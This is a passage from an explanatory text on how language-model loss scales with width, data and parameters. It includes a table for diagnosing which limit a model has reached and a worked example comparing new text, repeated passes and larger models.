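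The calculation behind the Welch bound gives a rough estimate of the width at which the law would start to fail. For a large number *n* of directions, the smallest possible average squared overlap is about 1/*d* multiplied by 1 − *d*/*n*. With Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens as *n*, the second factor lowers the overlap by only 3% at a width of 4,096, by 11% at 16,384, and by half at about 76,000.

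If a model with standard proportions were as wide as this vocabulary, each block would have 12 × 151,936² weights, or about 277 billion. The width law is therefore unlikely to stop holding for this reason in any model of a practical shape.

Liu and colleagues also regard the vocabulary size as only a lower limit on the number of things a model must distinguish. "Golden Gate Bridge" is a single thing that takes several tokens, and one token such as "bridge" can have several meanings. If language contains millions of independent features, the 1/*d* law could continue to hold at widths far beyond the vocabulary size. Nobody has tested this prediction on a language model, and it concerns only the width term. Depth, data and the irreducible loss would still limit the model, while wider feedforward layers could still store more facts.

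### Finding the limit of a particular model

The same disappointing loss can have different causes, but the causes respond differently to small changes in the model or its training.

| Symptom | Likely limit | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss falls while held-out loss rises | Too little distinct text | Replace some repeated text with new text, or add dropout |
| Extra text lowers the loss more than extra parameters do | Amount of training text | Halve the text and see how much the loss rises |
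| Extra parameters lower the loss more than extra text does | Model size | Halve the parameters and see how much the loss rises |
| At a fixed parameter count, a different ratio of width to depth lowers the loss | Shape | Try several shapes at a smaller size |
| Adding experts within the same memory raises the loss | Active parameters | Use fewer experts and a wider stream |
| Neither text nor parameters help measurably | The floor, or poor training settings | Change the learning rate or the quality of the text |

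If a mixture-of-experts model matches a dense model of the same total size on tests of factual knowledge but scores lower on mathematics, it probably has too few active parameters.

Suppose a team trains a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens and gets a loss of 2.13. It then trains a model with 100 billion parameters on the same text. This takes ten times the computation, but the loss falls only to 2.04.

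The team first compares the training loss near the end of the run with the loss on held-out text of the same kind. Both are about 2.04, and the model saw each training passage once, so memorisation is not the problem.

Next, the team estimates the size and data terms. Halving the text should raise the loss by 0.044, and halving the parameters should raise it by 0.020, so the shortage of text matters more. Repeating such large runs would be expensive, but the team can fit a formula to smaller ones. Videau and colleagues found that they could fit the formula by training only the smallest models on many amounts of text and models of many sizes on the smallest amounts. Among 404 existing runs, the runs of these two kinds used about a tenth of the total computation, and the formula fitted to them still predicted larger runs well.

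With 2 trillion tokens of new text, the formula predicts a loss of 1.96 for the 100-billion-parameter model. If there is no new text, the team can repeat what it has. Jha and colleagues report that Muennighoff and colleagues found about four passes over the same text to be nearly as good as new text for dense models. If that holds here, four passes over the 200 billion tokens would lower the loss to about 1.98. A trillion-parameter model trained for a single pass would need two and a half times as much computation as those four passes and reach only 2.00. Repetition tends to hurt larger models sooner, so the team should check the held-out loss after each pass and stop if it starts to rise.
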